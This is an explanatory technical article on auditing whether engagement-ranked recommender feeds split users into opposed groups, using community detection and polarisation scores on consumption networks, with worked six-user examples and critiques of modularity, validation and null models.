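# Using community detection on viewing data to test whether recommender feeds split users into opposed groups

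## What the test would have to show

A recommender is the software that chooses and orders the items a user sees on a platform such as YouTube, TikTok or X. Most large platforms tune theirs to hold attention, and critics argue that this sorts users into hostile camps. One way to check is community detection, a family of methods for finding tightly linked groups in a network. Researchers link users who watched, read or played the same items, use an algorithm to find clusters, and measure how little the clusters have in common. It is harder to determine whether the recommender contributed to any separation they find, because people sorted themselves by taste, language and friendship long before feeds existed.

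### How a feed chooses, and what a log records

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, the large platforms build feeds in three stages. The platform selects a pool of candidate items, scores each one for the user, and assembles a feed from the scores, adjusting for variety and inserting advertisements. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) put the pool for X's "For You" feed at about 1,700 posts each time a user opens it, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from accounts the user doesn't follow.

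"Optimising for engagement" has its precise meaning in the scoring stage. Engagement is what a user does with an item: watching, liking, sharing, replying. In the description that X (2026) published of its own system, a model reads the user's past engagement and predicts, for each candidate post, the probability of each possible response. The score is a weighted sum of those predictions:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

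Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. The company sets the weights and can change them at will. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026, so a one-in-ten chance of drawing a reply now adds 0.5 points to a post's score instead of 1.35. No term in the score refers to groups of users or to anyone's politics. If this kind of ranking splits an audience, the split is a by-product of predicting what each person will respond to.

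Platforms rely on engagement because they cannot observe enjoyment. The Knight First Amendment Institute knows of no platform that asks users what they thought of every item, so platforms use likes, comments and time spent instead. Engineers also judge their changes by engagement. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) presents a new way of finding candidate videos at TikTok as a success because engagement rose by about 4.1% for the kind of content it targeted and by 0.01% overall.

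The test starts from a consumption log, the platform's record of who consumed what. *Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) released one from Yandex's music service, with 4.79 billion events from a million users over about eleven months. Each listening event has an anonymous user number, a track number, a time, the track's length and the share of it that the user played. Another field, rare in public data, marks whether the user reached the track unaided or through a recommendation (48.74% of listens came through recommendations). The log omits tracks that the service offered and the user ignored, so it records consumption but not exposure, which is what the feed showed the user. It also doesn't record what listeners think of each other.

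### Where the worry came from

The worry predates modern feeds. In *Electronic Communities*, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997) used a model to ask whether the internet would bring a "global village" or "cyberbalkans". Each person in the model can keep up with only a few contacts. These are mixed when geography limits the choice, but once people can reach anyone, they choose the contacts they prefer. In one example, twelve people of three types all prefer their own type. When their access goes from local to global, an index of separation rises from 0.35 to 1, on a scale where 0 means everyone belongs to every community and 1 means no two communities share a member. If the same people have a taste for variety, better access can lower the index instead. The outcome depends on preferences, and nothing in the example requires a ranking model.

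In *Democracy and the Internet*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) warned of the "Daily Me", a news diet that each reader designs in advance. He still emphasised choice years later, telling the Harvard Gazette that "freedom of choice can produce self-sorting". He also linked separation to hostility through group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people who deliberate together to adopt a more extreme version of the view they started with. That mechanism requires discussion, but two people who watched the same video may never talk to each other, so a cluster in a viewing log is not enough to establish the kind of group Sunstein had in mind.

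In *Cynicism and Choice*, a reply to Sunstein, Iyengar disputed the premise that the older media had ever given citizens regular exposure to diverse perspectives. His objection still matters, because anyone who says that feeds widened a gap needs a better baseline than a flattering memory of television news.

The activist Eli Pariser moved the blame from readers to companies. In his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, he pointed out that two people who search Google for "Egypt" may get significantly different results because of their past clicks. The slides for his London lecture that June, Pariser and Kemerling's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), list what was new about such filters: they are "unique", "invisible" and "passive". People in Pariser's bubble, unlike readers of the Daily Me, do not knowingly choose it.

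Both men could be right about some users, and a log in which users fall into clusters fits either account. Both could also be wrong about the direction of the effect. Fleder, Hosanagar and Buja (2011), in *Recommender Systems and their Effects on Consumers*, observed that Sunstein had assumed without showing that recommenders fragment their audience. Others at the time expected the reverse, since a recommender introduces people to the tastes of others they would never otherwise meet.

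### Three statements in one

The claim that feeds split users into opposed groups contains three statements, and each needs its own proof.

1. Users form clusters, sharing more with their own cluster than chance would produce.
2. The clusters are opposed: their members disagree with, or dislike, the other side.
3. The ranking model caused the clusters, or widened the gap between them.

Consumption data can show whether users form separate groups, given a fair baseline for chance (modularity, the usual score, has one built in). Showing that the groups are opposed requires evidence about views or conduct, such as surveys, the text of replies, or labels on the content. Showing that the feed caused the split requires an estimate of what the same users would have consumed under a different feed. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 articles in *A survey on the impact of AI-based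 recommenders on human behaviours* and warned that it is hard to establish cause by only observing users under a single recommender.

Researchers do infer the third statement from the first. *Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection* (2025) reports that 78% of users' recorded interactions in the Gowalla dataset fell inside their own community, and treats this as evidence of a filter bubble effect in recommenders. But Gowalla records check-ins at physical places, and people check in near where they live, so residents of two distant cities would form two clearly separate clusters even without a recommender. The paper also compares recommended lists with users' past behaviour. This comparison is more relevant, but it doesn't show what those users would have done next with a different feed.

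### Narrower, further apart, or hostile

Inconsistent terminology is part of the problem. Pappalardo and colleagues found that writers use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably, and counted at least twelve definitions of polarisation in the literature. These terms cover at least three different changes: a user can come to consume a narrower range of content, groups of users can come to share less of what they consume (segregation), and groups can come to disagree or to dislike each other (opposition).

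Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, give exact measures for variety within users and distance between them. They place every item on a line according to its genre. Variety within users is the variance of the genres that one user consumes, averaged over all users. Spread between users is the variance of the users' average genres. Take an invented video site with four users and a line that runs from 0 (baking) to 10 (engine repair), where each user watches three videos:

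| Case | Users A and B watch | Users C and D watch | Variety within users | Spread between users | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8 | 6 | 0 | None |
| Narrowing only | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 0.67 | 0 | None |
| Segregation only | 0, 3, 6 | 4, 7, 10 | 6 | 4 | None |
| Opposition only | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8 | 6 | 0 | High |

Under narrowing, all four viewers end up watching the same few similar videos, so no two of them have grown further apart in what they watch. Under segregation, A and B have no videos in common with C and D, but each person watches as varied a mix as before. Under opposition, all four watch the same videos as at the start, but A and B have begun to insult C and D in the comments. The viewing log is then identical to the one at the start, so no statistic that researchers compute from it can detect the change.

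Anwar and colleagues define the filter bubble effect as the spread between users divided by the variety within them. This ratio is a handy summary, but it doesn't show which of the two changed. If variety within users fell from 6 to 2 in the segregation case while each user's average stayed the same, the ratio would triple.

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson give one example of separation without hostility and one with it. In the first, they imagine Adam Smith's butcher, brewer and baker each joining an online community of his own trade and losing touch without falling out. The second is the Bosnian, Serbian and Croatian newsgroups of the 1990s, which were as divided as the populations they came from. Segregation and opposition may even move in opposite directions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that ranking Twitter posts by users'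 stated preferences instead of by engagement reduced angry and out-group hostile content but may have reinforced echo chambers. A regulator who looked only at segregation could have concluded that the change made things worse.

### What else produces clusters

Suppose the clusters are real. At least five things could have produced them, and usually several do at once.

- Prior taste: people who like the same things consume the same things. Sunstein noted in 2001 that the ten television programmes most popular with African-Americans barely overlapped with the ten most popular among whites, and no personalised feed had chosen them. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) cites a finding that even users whom no recommendation guides behave as if they lived in filter bubbles.
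- Social ties: friends pass items to each other. On X the accounts that a user follows supply part of the candidate pool, so friendships shape the feed before the model has scored anything.
- Language and region: a viewer in Lisbon and a viewer in Osaka would share few videos under any feed. Platforms also put location into the ranking, and Pappalardo and colleagues describe an audit of TikTok in which language and location settings changed what the feed offered. This cause therefore works both outside the model and through it.
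- What creators supply: if nobody makes videos that two audiences both want, no ordering of the existing ones will bring the audiences together. Supply answers to ranking in turn, since TikTok, as the Knight First Amendment Institute notes, sometimes uses its ranking to secure a creator a minimum number of views and so encourage more production.
- The ranking model: by showing some items to some users and withholding them from others, it can create clusters or widen those that the other causes began.

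An analyst cannot simply measure each cause and subtract it, because platforms retrain their models on what users did, which depended on what the previous model showed them. This feedback loop makes true preference and the effect of earlier recommendations hard to tell apart in the data. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call this problem algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*.

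Suppose, for example, that a user offered equal numbers of cooking and football videos picks cooking three times out of five. Her odds are 3 to 2, and in the first week her log shows 60% cooking. If the model simply matches each week's feed to the previous week's viewing, her odds of 3 to 2 now act on a feed that already leans 3 to 2, which gives 9 to 4, or 69% cooking. A week later it is 77%, though her taste has not changed. A second user with the opposite leaning would drift to 23% cooking, so the gap between the two would have grown from 20 percentage points to 54. An analyst who opened the log in the third week would see two well-separated viewers and could not recover the 60% and 40% that an even feed would have produced.

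Real models learn from all users at once, which can make users more alike instead of driving them apart. In simulations by Chaney and colleagues, the feedback loop made users' behaviour more similar. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) found settings in which feedback seemed to reduce this convergence. So the existence of a loop does not settle whether it drives users apart.

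### Why auditors like a measure without labels

A consumption network leaves much open, but it appeals to auditors mainly because the data for a more precise audit is hard to get. *A Network-centric Framework for Auditing Recommendation Systems* (2019) lists what a precise audit would require: the algorithm, the catalogue it works on, and users' reactions to the recommendations. Commercial sites publish none of these in full. The paper instead uses a network of items joined by recommendations, which needs no user data. Even when a company opens its code, the release can be incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer examined X's 2025 release, roughly 615,000 lines, and found 13 points where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release leaves out. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

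The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess risks to civic discourse, among other things, and gives vetted researchers a route to non-public data. A table of users and items is a modest request under this law. With it, the auditor doesn't have to label millions of videos by political leaning, on a left-right scale that transfers poorly between countries and means nothing for most music or cookery. Fleder and colleagues linked two users whenever both had added a song by the same artist to their libraries, so they never had to decide what any artist stood for. They conceded that people had chosen to join the recommendation service, perhaps because they already wanted more music, and no way of drawing the network could correct for that.

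## From viewing logs to communities

An analyst constructs communities from a viewing log by choosing which records to keep, what counts as a link between two users, and which algorithm divides the network. Changing any of these choices can make clusters appear or disappear even though the users' behaviour stays the same.

### Which records to keep

If every play counts as consumption, two users can be linked by a video that neither of them watched. In *Evaluating the Fairness of News Recommender Algorithms Within Detected User Communities*, Steindl (2024) built networks of 12,724 readers of the Austrian news site Der Standard and ignored any article view shorter than 15 seconds. Steindl also kept only news articles, leaving out recipes, puzzles and live reports.

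Narrowing the material matters because a log that mixes topics tends to yield clusters of topics. Tumminello, Miccichè and colleagues (2010), in *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems*, linked films that shared actors and found groups that matched country, language and genre. Arthur (2019), in *Modularity and Projection of Bipartite Networks*, treats this kind of result as a sanity check, since an algorithm that puts all Italian actors in one community and all French actors in another "is probably working as intended". But for an auditor looking for political camps, correctly detected language groups can hide the political split. Keeping only political items helps, but it leaves fewer items per user, so more of the overlaps are due to chance.

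The time window also affects which audiences appear connected. Someone who watches cookery in spring and football in autumn connects the two audiences in a yearly log but not in any monthly one. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, studied retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets on Twitter from 2018 to 2022, one month at a time. They judged that a longer window might mix relations that had since changed, and that a shorter one might hold too little data.

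Pisani and colleagues also kept only users who had retweeted in every month of a calendar year. This cut the monthly population from between 60,000 and 370,000 people to between 7,400 and 9,400, and the findings may not apply to casual retweeters. Steindl instead removed the most active readers, those above the 99.7th percentile of activity. Someone who has watched half the catalogue shares an item with nearly everyone, so a few such people can link otherwise separate audiences.

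### From two kinds of node to one

The remaining records form a consumption network, in which a link joins each user to every item they consumed. The network is bipartite, meaning that no link joins two users or two items. Most community-detection software is built for networks with a single kind of node, so analysts usually project the network by linking users who share an item, often weighting each link by the number of items shared. They can also project onto items by linking those that have users in common. Pisani and colleagues did this, treating Twitter accounts as items, so their communities are sets of politicians and outlets with common retweeters, and one retweeter can belong to the audience of several communities.

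Projection gives popular items disproportionate weight, because an item with n viewers creates n(n − 1)/2 links between users. One video with 10,000 viewers creates about 50 million links, whereas a thousand videos with ten viewers each, which account for just as many views, create 45,000 in total. The popular video therefore obscures any pattern in the small ones. A common correction divides an item's contribution to each link by n − 1, which gives the popular video and the thousand small videos the same total weight.

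Unequal activity also distorts the weights. Suppose one reader has opened 5 articles and another has opened 500, including those 5. Steindl tried three similarity measures, which score this pair differently. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared articles by the number that either reader opened, giving 0.01. The cosine index divides it by the square root of the product of the two readers' totals, giving 0.1. The overlap coefficient divides it by the smaller total, giving 1, a perfect match.

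Analysts then often discard weak links, and *Inferring monopartite projections of bipartite networks* (2016) calls the arbitrary cut-off a major drawback. Steindl found that the agreement between two algorithms, Louvain and Infomap, depended heavily on the cut-off. He measured agreement by normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones. In a network of readers who had voted on each other's comments, agreement was 0.01 when every positive link counted. Requiring a weight of at least four net votes raised it to 0.73 but removed about 3,400 of the 12,535 readers and almost nine tenths of the links. In a version that recorded who had voted for whom, agreement reached 0.49 at a threshold of three and fell back to 0.01 at four.

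In the networks that Steindl built from article views, the data closest to a viewing log, agreement between community detection algorithms never exceeded 0.17. With the overlap coefficient, Infomap put every reader into one community while Louvain found four large ones, so the choice of algorithm determined whether readers appeared divided at all.

### Testing each link against chance

A statistically validated projection replaces the arbitrary cut-off with a test. Suppose a catalogue has N items, and two users consumed n₁ and n₂ of them. If both had picked at random, the probability of exactly X shared items would follow the hypergeometric distribution, the formula for drawing from an urn without replacement:

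P(X) = C(n₁, X) × C(N − n₁, n₂ − X) / C(N, n₂)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Tumminello and colleagues add up these probabilities for the observed overlap and every larger one. They keep the link only if the total, the p-value, is very small.

The significance threshold for each pair of users has to be very small because a log contains so many pairs. The Bonferroni correction divides the tolerated error rate by the number of tests. Ten thousand users make about 50 million pairs, so an overall rate of 1% leaves 2 in 10 billion for each pair. In a catalogue of 1,000 videos, two people who watched only the same three videos would not be linked, because the probability of that match by chance is 60 in 10 billion. Light users therefore end up without links, however alike they are. In the film network of Tumminello and colleagues, the Bonferroni correction kept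 1% of the links and 16% of the films. A milder correction, which controls the share of false links among those kept, retained 7% of the links and 47% of the films.

Links that pass the Bonferroni test are trustworthy, because none survived it when Tumminello and colleagues rewired their networks at random. A missing link is much weaker evidence that two nodes are unrelated. In their data on 66 organisms that share gene families, the Bonferroni correction left seven separate clusters and eight isolated organisms, while the milder correction gave one connected network. An auditor who measured separation on the stricter version would report complete segregation that the correction had created. *A primer on statistically validated networks* (2019) lists detecting the cores of communities among the method's uses, which is safer than measuring the gaps between them.

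The urn also treats every item as equally popular. Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, derived a correction for sparse networks:

expected overlap ≈ (n₁ × n₂ / N) × (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the variance of item popularity divided by the square of its mean. If two users each watch 50 of 1,000 videos, the urn predicts 2.5 in common. With ρ = 3, a plausible order of magnitude for a catalogue with a few big hits, the prediction is 10. Two people with nine videos in common would look like kindred spirits in the urn test, although their overlap is slightly below what popularity alone predicts.

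Catalano and Mantegna compared the urn test with a stricter null model, a randomised network in which every node on both sides keeps its exact number of links. In the gene data, the urn test validated too many links, 2,067 against the stricter model's 882. In a recipe database, where recipes have similar numbers of ingredients, it validated too few, 293 against 373. Viewing logs are likely to behave more like the gene data, because they contain a few hits and many rarely watched titles.

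The stricter model requires a lot of computation, because resolving a probability of 2 in 10 billion takes at least 5 billion shuffled networks. A version that needs less computation preserves the link counts only on average. In the gene data, it produced no links that the stricter model rejected, but it missed 278 of the 882 that the stricter model found.

### Modularity with one kind of node and with two

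Analysts compare ways of dividing a network by their modularity: the share of links that fall inside communities, minus the share that random linking would put there if every node kept its degree (its number of links). For a projection,

Q = Σ [ L / m − (K / 2m)² ]

The sum is over the communities, where m is the number of links in the network, L is the number of links inside a community, and K is the sum of its members' degrees. Putting everyone in one community gives zero.

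Random linking in this formula can join any two nodes, but in a consumption network two users can never link directly. Barber (2007), in *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks*, therefore allowed random links only between the two sides. Each community then contains both users and items:

Q = Σ [ L / m − (K × D) / m² ]

Now m is the number of links between users and items, K is the total degree of a community's users, and D is the total degree of its items.

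In an example with six users, A, B and C watch item 1; D, E and F watch item 2; and C and D also watch item 3. The user projection is two triangles joined by the link C–D. Six of its seven links fall inside the triangles, and each triangle has half of the total degree, so the modularity is Q = 6/7 − 2 × (7/14)² = 0.357. The bipartite network has eight links. If item 3 is grouped with D, E, F and item 2, seven of the eight links fall inside the groups, and Barber's formula gives 7/8 − (4 × 3 + 4 × 5)/64 = 0.375. If C and D stop watching item 3, no links connect the two groups and both scores rise to 0.5.

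| Division of the users | Modularity of the projection | Bipartite modularity |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D, E, F | 0.357 | 0.375 |
| A, B and C, D and E, F | 0.082 | 0.438 |
| A, B, C and D, E, F, after C and D drop item 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, three groups, each gathered around one item, score highest by Barber's formula, but the same division gets a very low score on the projection. The projection doesn't record that a single item produced all three links of each triangle, so the triangles look more tightly knit than they are. Whether these people form two camps with a bridge or two camps with a small group in between therefore depends on the formula. Counting communities would also mislead. When C and D drop item 3, the users become more separate, yet the best number of communities by Barber's score falls from three to two.

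The disagreement also occurs in real data. Barber tested his method on records of 18 women who attended 14 social events in Mississippi in the 1930s. The best division he found had four groups and a bipartite modularity of 0.346. In an unweighted projection, where a link means only that two women attended some event together, the same division scored below zero, which is worse than no division.

### How the algorithms search

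Six users can be divided into groups in 203 ways, and twenty users in about 52 trillion, so no one can try every division of a real network. The Louvain algorithm, which Blondel and colleagues published in 2008, instead improves a single division step by step. It starts with every node in its own community, visits the nodes in turn and moves each to the neighbouring community where the move raises modularity most. When no single move raises modularity further, it collapses each community into one node and repeats the process on the smaller network.

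In the six-user projection, the score would rise by 0.102 if A joined B and by 0.082 if A joined C. The second gain is smaller because C has more links, which makes a link between A and C more likely by chance. So A joins B. C joins them next, and D, E and F eventually form a second community in the same way. Each community is then collapsed into a single node, with one link between the two. Merging them would reduce the score to zero, so the search stops.

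Louvain can leave a community disconnected when it moves a node that held the community together, because the remaining members may have no path to each other within it. In a viewing network, this would group two audiences that have no links between them. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2019), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected in their tests. Their Leiden algorithm always produces connected communities. Before each collapse, it adds a refinement stage that finds well-connected parts within each community. It then collapses those parts instead of the whole community, so that later rounds can still separate them.

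Pisani and colleagues use Leiden to find communities of accounts, then take the maximised modularity as their measure of segregation. Leiden does not correct faults in modularity, so any such fault affects their results.

The outcome also depends on where the search starts. Barber's algorithm assigns each user to the best group given the items' current groups, then reassigns the items in the same way, and repeats until nothing improves. For the six users, it reaches 0.438 if each item starts in its own group, but it can stop at 0.375 if items 2 and 3 start together. Arthur ran every algorithm ten times on each synthetic network and kept the best result. Ten runs is a sensible minimum for much larger networks.

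### Inferring groups instead

A stochastic block model is a model of how a network is generated. Every user and every item belongs to a hidden group, and the chance that a user consumes an item depends only on their two groups. To fit the model, the analyst looks for the groups that make the observed data most probable. More groups always improve the fit, so the method has to penalize extra groups. One approach is to choose the division that gives the shortest complete description of the data, including the bits needed to describe the groups.

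In a simple version of the calculation for the six users, describing the data without groups takes 21.0 bits to state how many people watched each item and then which ones. Describing it with two groups takes 6 bits to state who belongs to which group, 12 for the number of viewers of each item in each group, and 3.2 for which member of each group watched item 3. The total is 21.2 bits, so using groups doesn't shorten the description.

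If both camps double to six people, with one person from each still watching item 3, the description takes 34.0 bits with groups and 36.9 without, so dividing the users into two camps is justified. Modularity was a fairly high 0.357 for the original six users, but it did not indicate that six people were too few to tell whether the division was justified.

The groups found still depend on the model used. The basic stochastic block model can divide people into heavy and light viewers instead of groups with different tastes, because that division also fits the data well. The degree-corrected version, which Karrer and Newman introduced in 2011, largely removes this problem by giving each node its own level of activity.

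### Why small groups disappear

In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007) showed that maximizing modularity can miss small communities in a large network, however clear they are. Merging two communities with l links between them changes modularity by l/m − K₁K₂/(2m²), where m is the number of links in the network and K₁ and K₂ are the communities' total degrees. Merging them therefore raises modularity whenever K₁K₂ is smaller than 2ml.

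For the two triangles, K₁K₂ is 49 and 2ml is 14, so they stay separate. If the log also covers other users, with 18 links among themselves and none to the original six, the network has 25 links and 2ml is 50. Merging the triangles now raises the score, even though the links among the original six users haven't changed. In a network of a million links, merging two groups of 38 users raises the score even if everyone within each group is linked to everyone else in it and only one link runs between the groups. Barber expected a similar limit for the bipartite score.

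An auditor could therefore miss small, closed communities on platforms large enough to attract regulation. Network growth can also change which groups the algorithm finds, which makes comparisons over time harder.

The usual remedy is a resolution parameter, λ, which multiplies the chance term in the formula. Merging two groups then increases modularity only if λK₁K₂ is smaller than 2ml, so in the 25-link network a λ slightly above 1.02 separates the triangles again. Raising λ too far breaks up real groups. In the original six-user projection, the two triangles are the best division for every λ between 0.29 and 2.33; they merge below that range and break up above it. Analysts scan many values and look for divisions that persist over a wide range, as this one does. A platform with both huge and tiny communities may have no single value that suits both.

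Arthur built networks with four known communities and found that the community detection algorithms were more likely to split these communities than to merge them, especially when users had few links. A long list of small clusters is therefore poor evidence that an audience has fragmented.

### Many divisions with nearly the same score

If a projection has 20 equal clusters with no links between them, the correct division has a modularity of 0.95. Merging any one of the 190 pairs of clusters is wrong, but lowers modularity only to 0.945. Allowing several mergers at once produces many more wrong divisions with high scores. *Performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2010) showed that the number of near-best divisions typically grows exponentially with the number of clusters, and that these divisions can differ greatly.

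Arthur found the same problem in real data. Five procedures divided a network of 16,726 scientists and their papers, and all five divisions scored between 0.85 and 0.88 on a version of modularity adapted to projections. Yet the agreement between two of the divisions was only 0.67, on the scale where 1 means identical. Divisions with nearly equal scores could therefore group the scientists noticeably differently.

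Repeated runs at least expose the problem. Consensus clustering goes further by recording how often each pair of users lands in the same community, say over 100 runs, and then clustering those counts. Pairs grouped together in 95 runs are a safer basis for conclusions than pairs grouped together in 50, and users who keep switching communities are worth reporting as unplaced. But all the runs share the algorithm's biases. If the resolution limit favours merging two small groups, all 100 runs may merge them, and the consensus will look perfect. Running a different kind of algorithm is a stricter test, and in Steindl's article-view networks, different kinds of algorithm did not find the same communities.

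### Whether there is a true number of clusters

Fleder and colleagues thought clustering was the wrong tool for deciding whether a recommender fragments its users. They argued that no clustering method has a "true" number of clusters, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison for every possible number and would struggle to draw a firm conclusion. Fleder and colleagues instead measured the network distance between every pair of music listeners.

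Scanning resolutions comes close to the exercise Fleder and colleagues thought unprofitable, but it sometimes works. If users are more separate under one feed than under another at every resolution, the number of clusters no longer matters. If the order flips at some resolutions, the comparison still depends on that number. Repeated runs and consensus only reduce the effect of chance on the search. Inference gives a principled number, but it is the one that best describes the data under one model, and a different model may give another. None of these remedies finds a true number of clusters, so Fleder and colleagues were right about that. Their distances avoid the count but still depend on how the links are defined. Most of the extra links in their network disappeared once they held the number of purchases constant.

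An audit can often do without the true number of communities, because it only needs to compare groups over time. The analyst can fix the communities before a feed changes and then measure whether the same groups have more or less viewing in common afterwards. If the six users are fixed in two groups, A, B, C and D, E, F, losing item 3 raises both versions of modularity, regardless of how one would classify the middle pair.

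An algorithm that maximises modularity on the first period's data fits that period's coincidences as well as lasting patterns. The coincidences will not recur, so the same groups will tend to look less separate in the second period even if the feed stays the same. The analyst can remove most of this bias by finding the groups in one random half of the first period's records and taking the starting score from the other half. The analyst also needs a comparison group of users whose feed did not change, to allow for shifts in taste and supply.

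## Scoring how separate and how opposed the groups are

Once the groups are fixed, the analyst has to score the gap between them, and modularity is one of many ways to do it. *Network polarization, filter bubbles, and echo chambers* (Interian, Marzo and colleagues, 2023) reviews 78 publications that measure how divided a network is or try to reduce the division. Most scores compare what people share within their group with what they share across groups. With nearly all of these scores, a random network can score high, and a high score on a real network doesn't show that the groups disagree about anything.

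### Counting links

The simplest scores require only counting links. In the six-user projection, six links are inside the two triangles (A, B, C and D, E, F) and one, C–D, connects them.

Internal density is the share of the possible links within a group that exist. For a group with n members and L links among them,

internal density = L / [n(n − 1)/2]

Each triangle has all three of its possible links, so its density is 1. One of the nine possible links between the groups exists, so the density between them is 0.11. Density falls as groups grow. A group of 1,000 people who each have ten links within it has a density of 0.01, however closed the group is.

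Conductance is the share of a group's link ends that lead out of it:

conductance = links leaving the group / total degree of its members

The members of each triangle have a total degree of 7, and one link leaves the triangle, so the score is 1/7, or about 0.14. A lower score means a more closed group. If the two groups differ in total degree, analysts usually divide by the smaller total.

The E-I index, which Krackhardt and Stern introduced in 1988, compares external links (E) with internal ones (I):

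E-I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

For the six users, this is (1 − 6)/7 = −0.71. The scale runs from −1, where every link is within a group, to 1, where every link crosses between groups.

Unequal group sizes distort the E-I index. If links join people at random and one group has 90% of the people, 82% of the links fall inside a group by chance, and the index is −0.64. Preti, Riondato and colleagues (2025), in *DSP*, found the same average, with the sign reversed, across 1,000 random networks. The adaptive E-I index avoids this by comparing link densities instead of link counts, and it averaged zero in the same networks. For the six users it is 0.80, where 1 means complete separation.

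### Following paths and distances

Other scores take account of where the links lie. Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying Controversy in Social Media*, designed random walk controversy to capture how likely a user on one side is to meet prominent content from the other. The analyst marks the users with the most links on each side as influencers. A walk starts at a random user, follows random links and stops at the first influencer it reaches. For sides X and Y,

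RWC = P(XX) × P(YY) − P(XY) × P(YX)

where P(XY) is the probability that a walk started in X, given that it ended in Y. A score of 1 means that no walk crosses. At 0, the side where a walk ends gives no hint of where it began.

In the six-user network, C and D have the most links, so they are the influencers. A walk from A or B must reach C before it can reach D, so no walk crosses and the score is 1, even though C and D have a video in common. If A and F were the influencers, the score would be 0.71.

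Boundary polarisation comes from Guerra, Meira and colleagues (2013), in *A Measure of Polarization on Social Media Networks Based on Community Boundaries*. A boundary user has at least one link to the other group and at least one to a member of their own group who has no such link. For each boundary user, the analyst counts links to internal users (I) and links to other boundary users (B), then averages

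I / (I + B) − 0.5

over the whole boundary. Positive values mean that people at the border lean towards their own side. C has two internal links and one boundary link, as does D, so the score is 2/3 − 1/2 = 0.17. If C and D stopped sharing a video, no boundary would remain and the score would have no value, so it cannot describe complete separation.

The silhouette, a standard tool of cluster analysis, uses distances:

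silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a user's average distance to the rest of their own group, and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. If distance is the number of steps along links, A scores 0.63 and C, who is closer to the other group, scores 0.40. The average for all six users is 0.55. An analyst can also measure distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar users close together. *Quantifying the Echo Chamber Effect* (2023) uses embeddings, and its distance-based score was higher for debates on guns and abortion than for uncontroversial topics.

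| Score | Six-user network | Separated end of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.14 | 0 |
| E-I index | −0.71 | −1 |
| Adaptive E-I index | 0.80 | 1 |
| Boundary polarisation | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Random walk controversy | 1 | 1 |
| Silhouette | 0.55 | 1 |

Depending on which of these scores is used, the same seven links count as anything from one-third separated to completely separated. A figure such as "0.6" in an audit therefore means little unless the reader knows which score was used, its scale and the value it would give for a network without camps.

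### High scores from random networks

Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021), in *Separating Polarization from Noise*, tested how eight scores behave on networks without camps. Six were modularity, the two E-I indices, boundary polarisation, random walk controversy and its adaptive version, in which the number of influencers depends on group size. The seventh, betweenness centrality controversy, measures whether links between the groups carry more of the network's shortest paths than links inside them. In the six-user network, for nine of the fifteen pairs of users, the shortest path runs through the C–D link. The eighth, dipole polarisation, assigns opinions of 1 and −1 to the two sides' influencers, lets these spread along the links and measures how far apart the two sides end up.

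The data were 203 Twitter networks, each linking people who posted under particular hashtags to those who retweeted them. Of these, 150 came from single hashtags popular during Finland's 2019 parliamentary election, 33 from broader topics in the same election, such as climate change, and 20 from Garimella and colleagues. The average network had about 4,000 users with three links each. An algorithm called METIS split each network into two large groups with as few links between them as it could find.

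When Salloum and colleagues scored random networks with no groups in them, none of the eight scores was reliably zero. In sparse networks modularity reached about 0.5, and betweenness centrality controversy fell to zero only at about ten links per user, more than three times the average in the Twitter data. This is partly because METIS searches for the best split, and a sparse network nearly always has a split with few links across it.

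They also shuffled each real network, rewiring its links at random while keeping each user's number of links the same. Random walk controversy for #leadersdebate, from the 2015 British election campaign, was 0.57 before shuffling and 0.27 after it, so almost half of the score came from the size of the network and the way links were spread among users. For #translaw, from the Finnish election, the score was 0.68 before shuffling and 0.74 after it. That network has hubs, which are users with many links, and a random walk tends to end at a hub before it can cross to the other side, whether or not the network has camps. An auditor who relied on the raw scores would have judged #translaw more divided than #leadersdebate.

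The number of links matters most when auditing a feed. If a new ranking model makes users more active, the network gains links, and the raw score can fall even if people are as divided as before. Salloum and colleagues give the example of a 2018 field experiment by Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. If Bail's team had used random walk controversy, and the treatment had also increased activity, they could have reached the opposite conclusion.

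### Subtracting what chance produces

The correction that Salloum and colleagues propose compares each network with shuffled versions of itself:

1. Split the real network into two groups and score the split.
2. Rewire the network at random, keeping every user's number of links.
3. Split the rewired network with the same algorithm and score it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (they used 500 shuffles) and average the scores.
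5. Subtract the average from the real score.

This leaves 0.57 − 0.27 = 0.30 for #leadersdebate and 0.68 − 0.74 = −0.06 for #translaw, so #leadersdebate now has the higher score. A second version also divides the result by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores, to allow for how much they vary.

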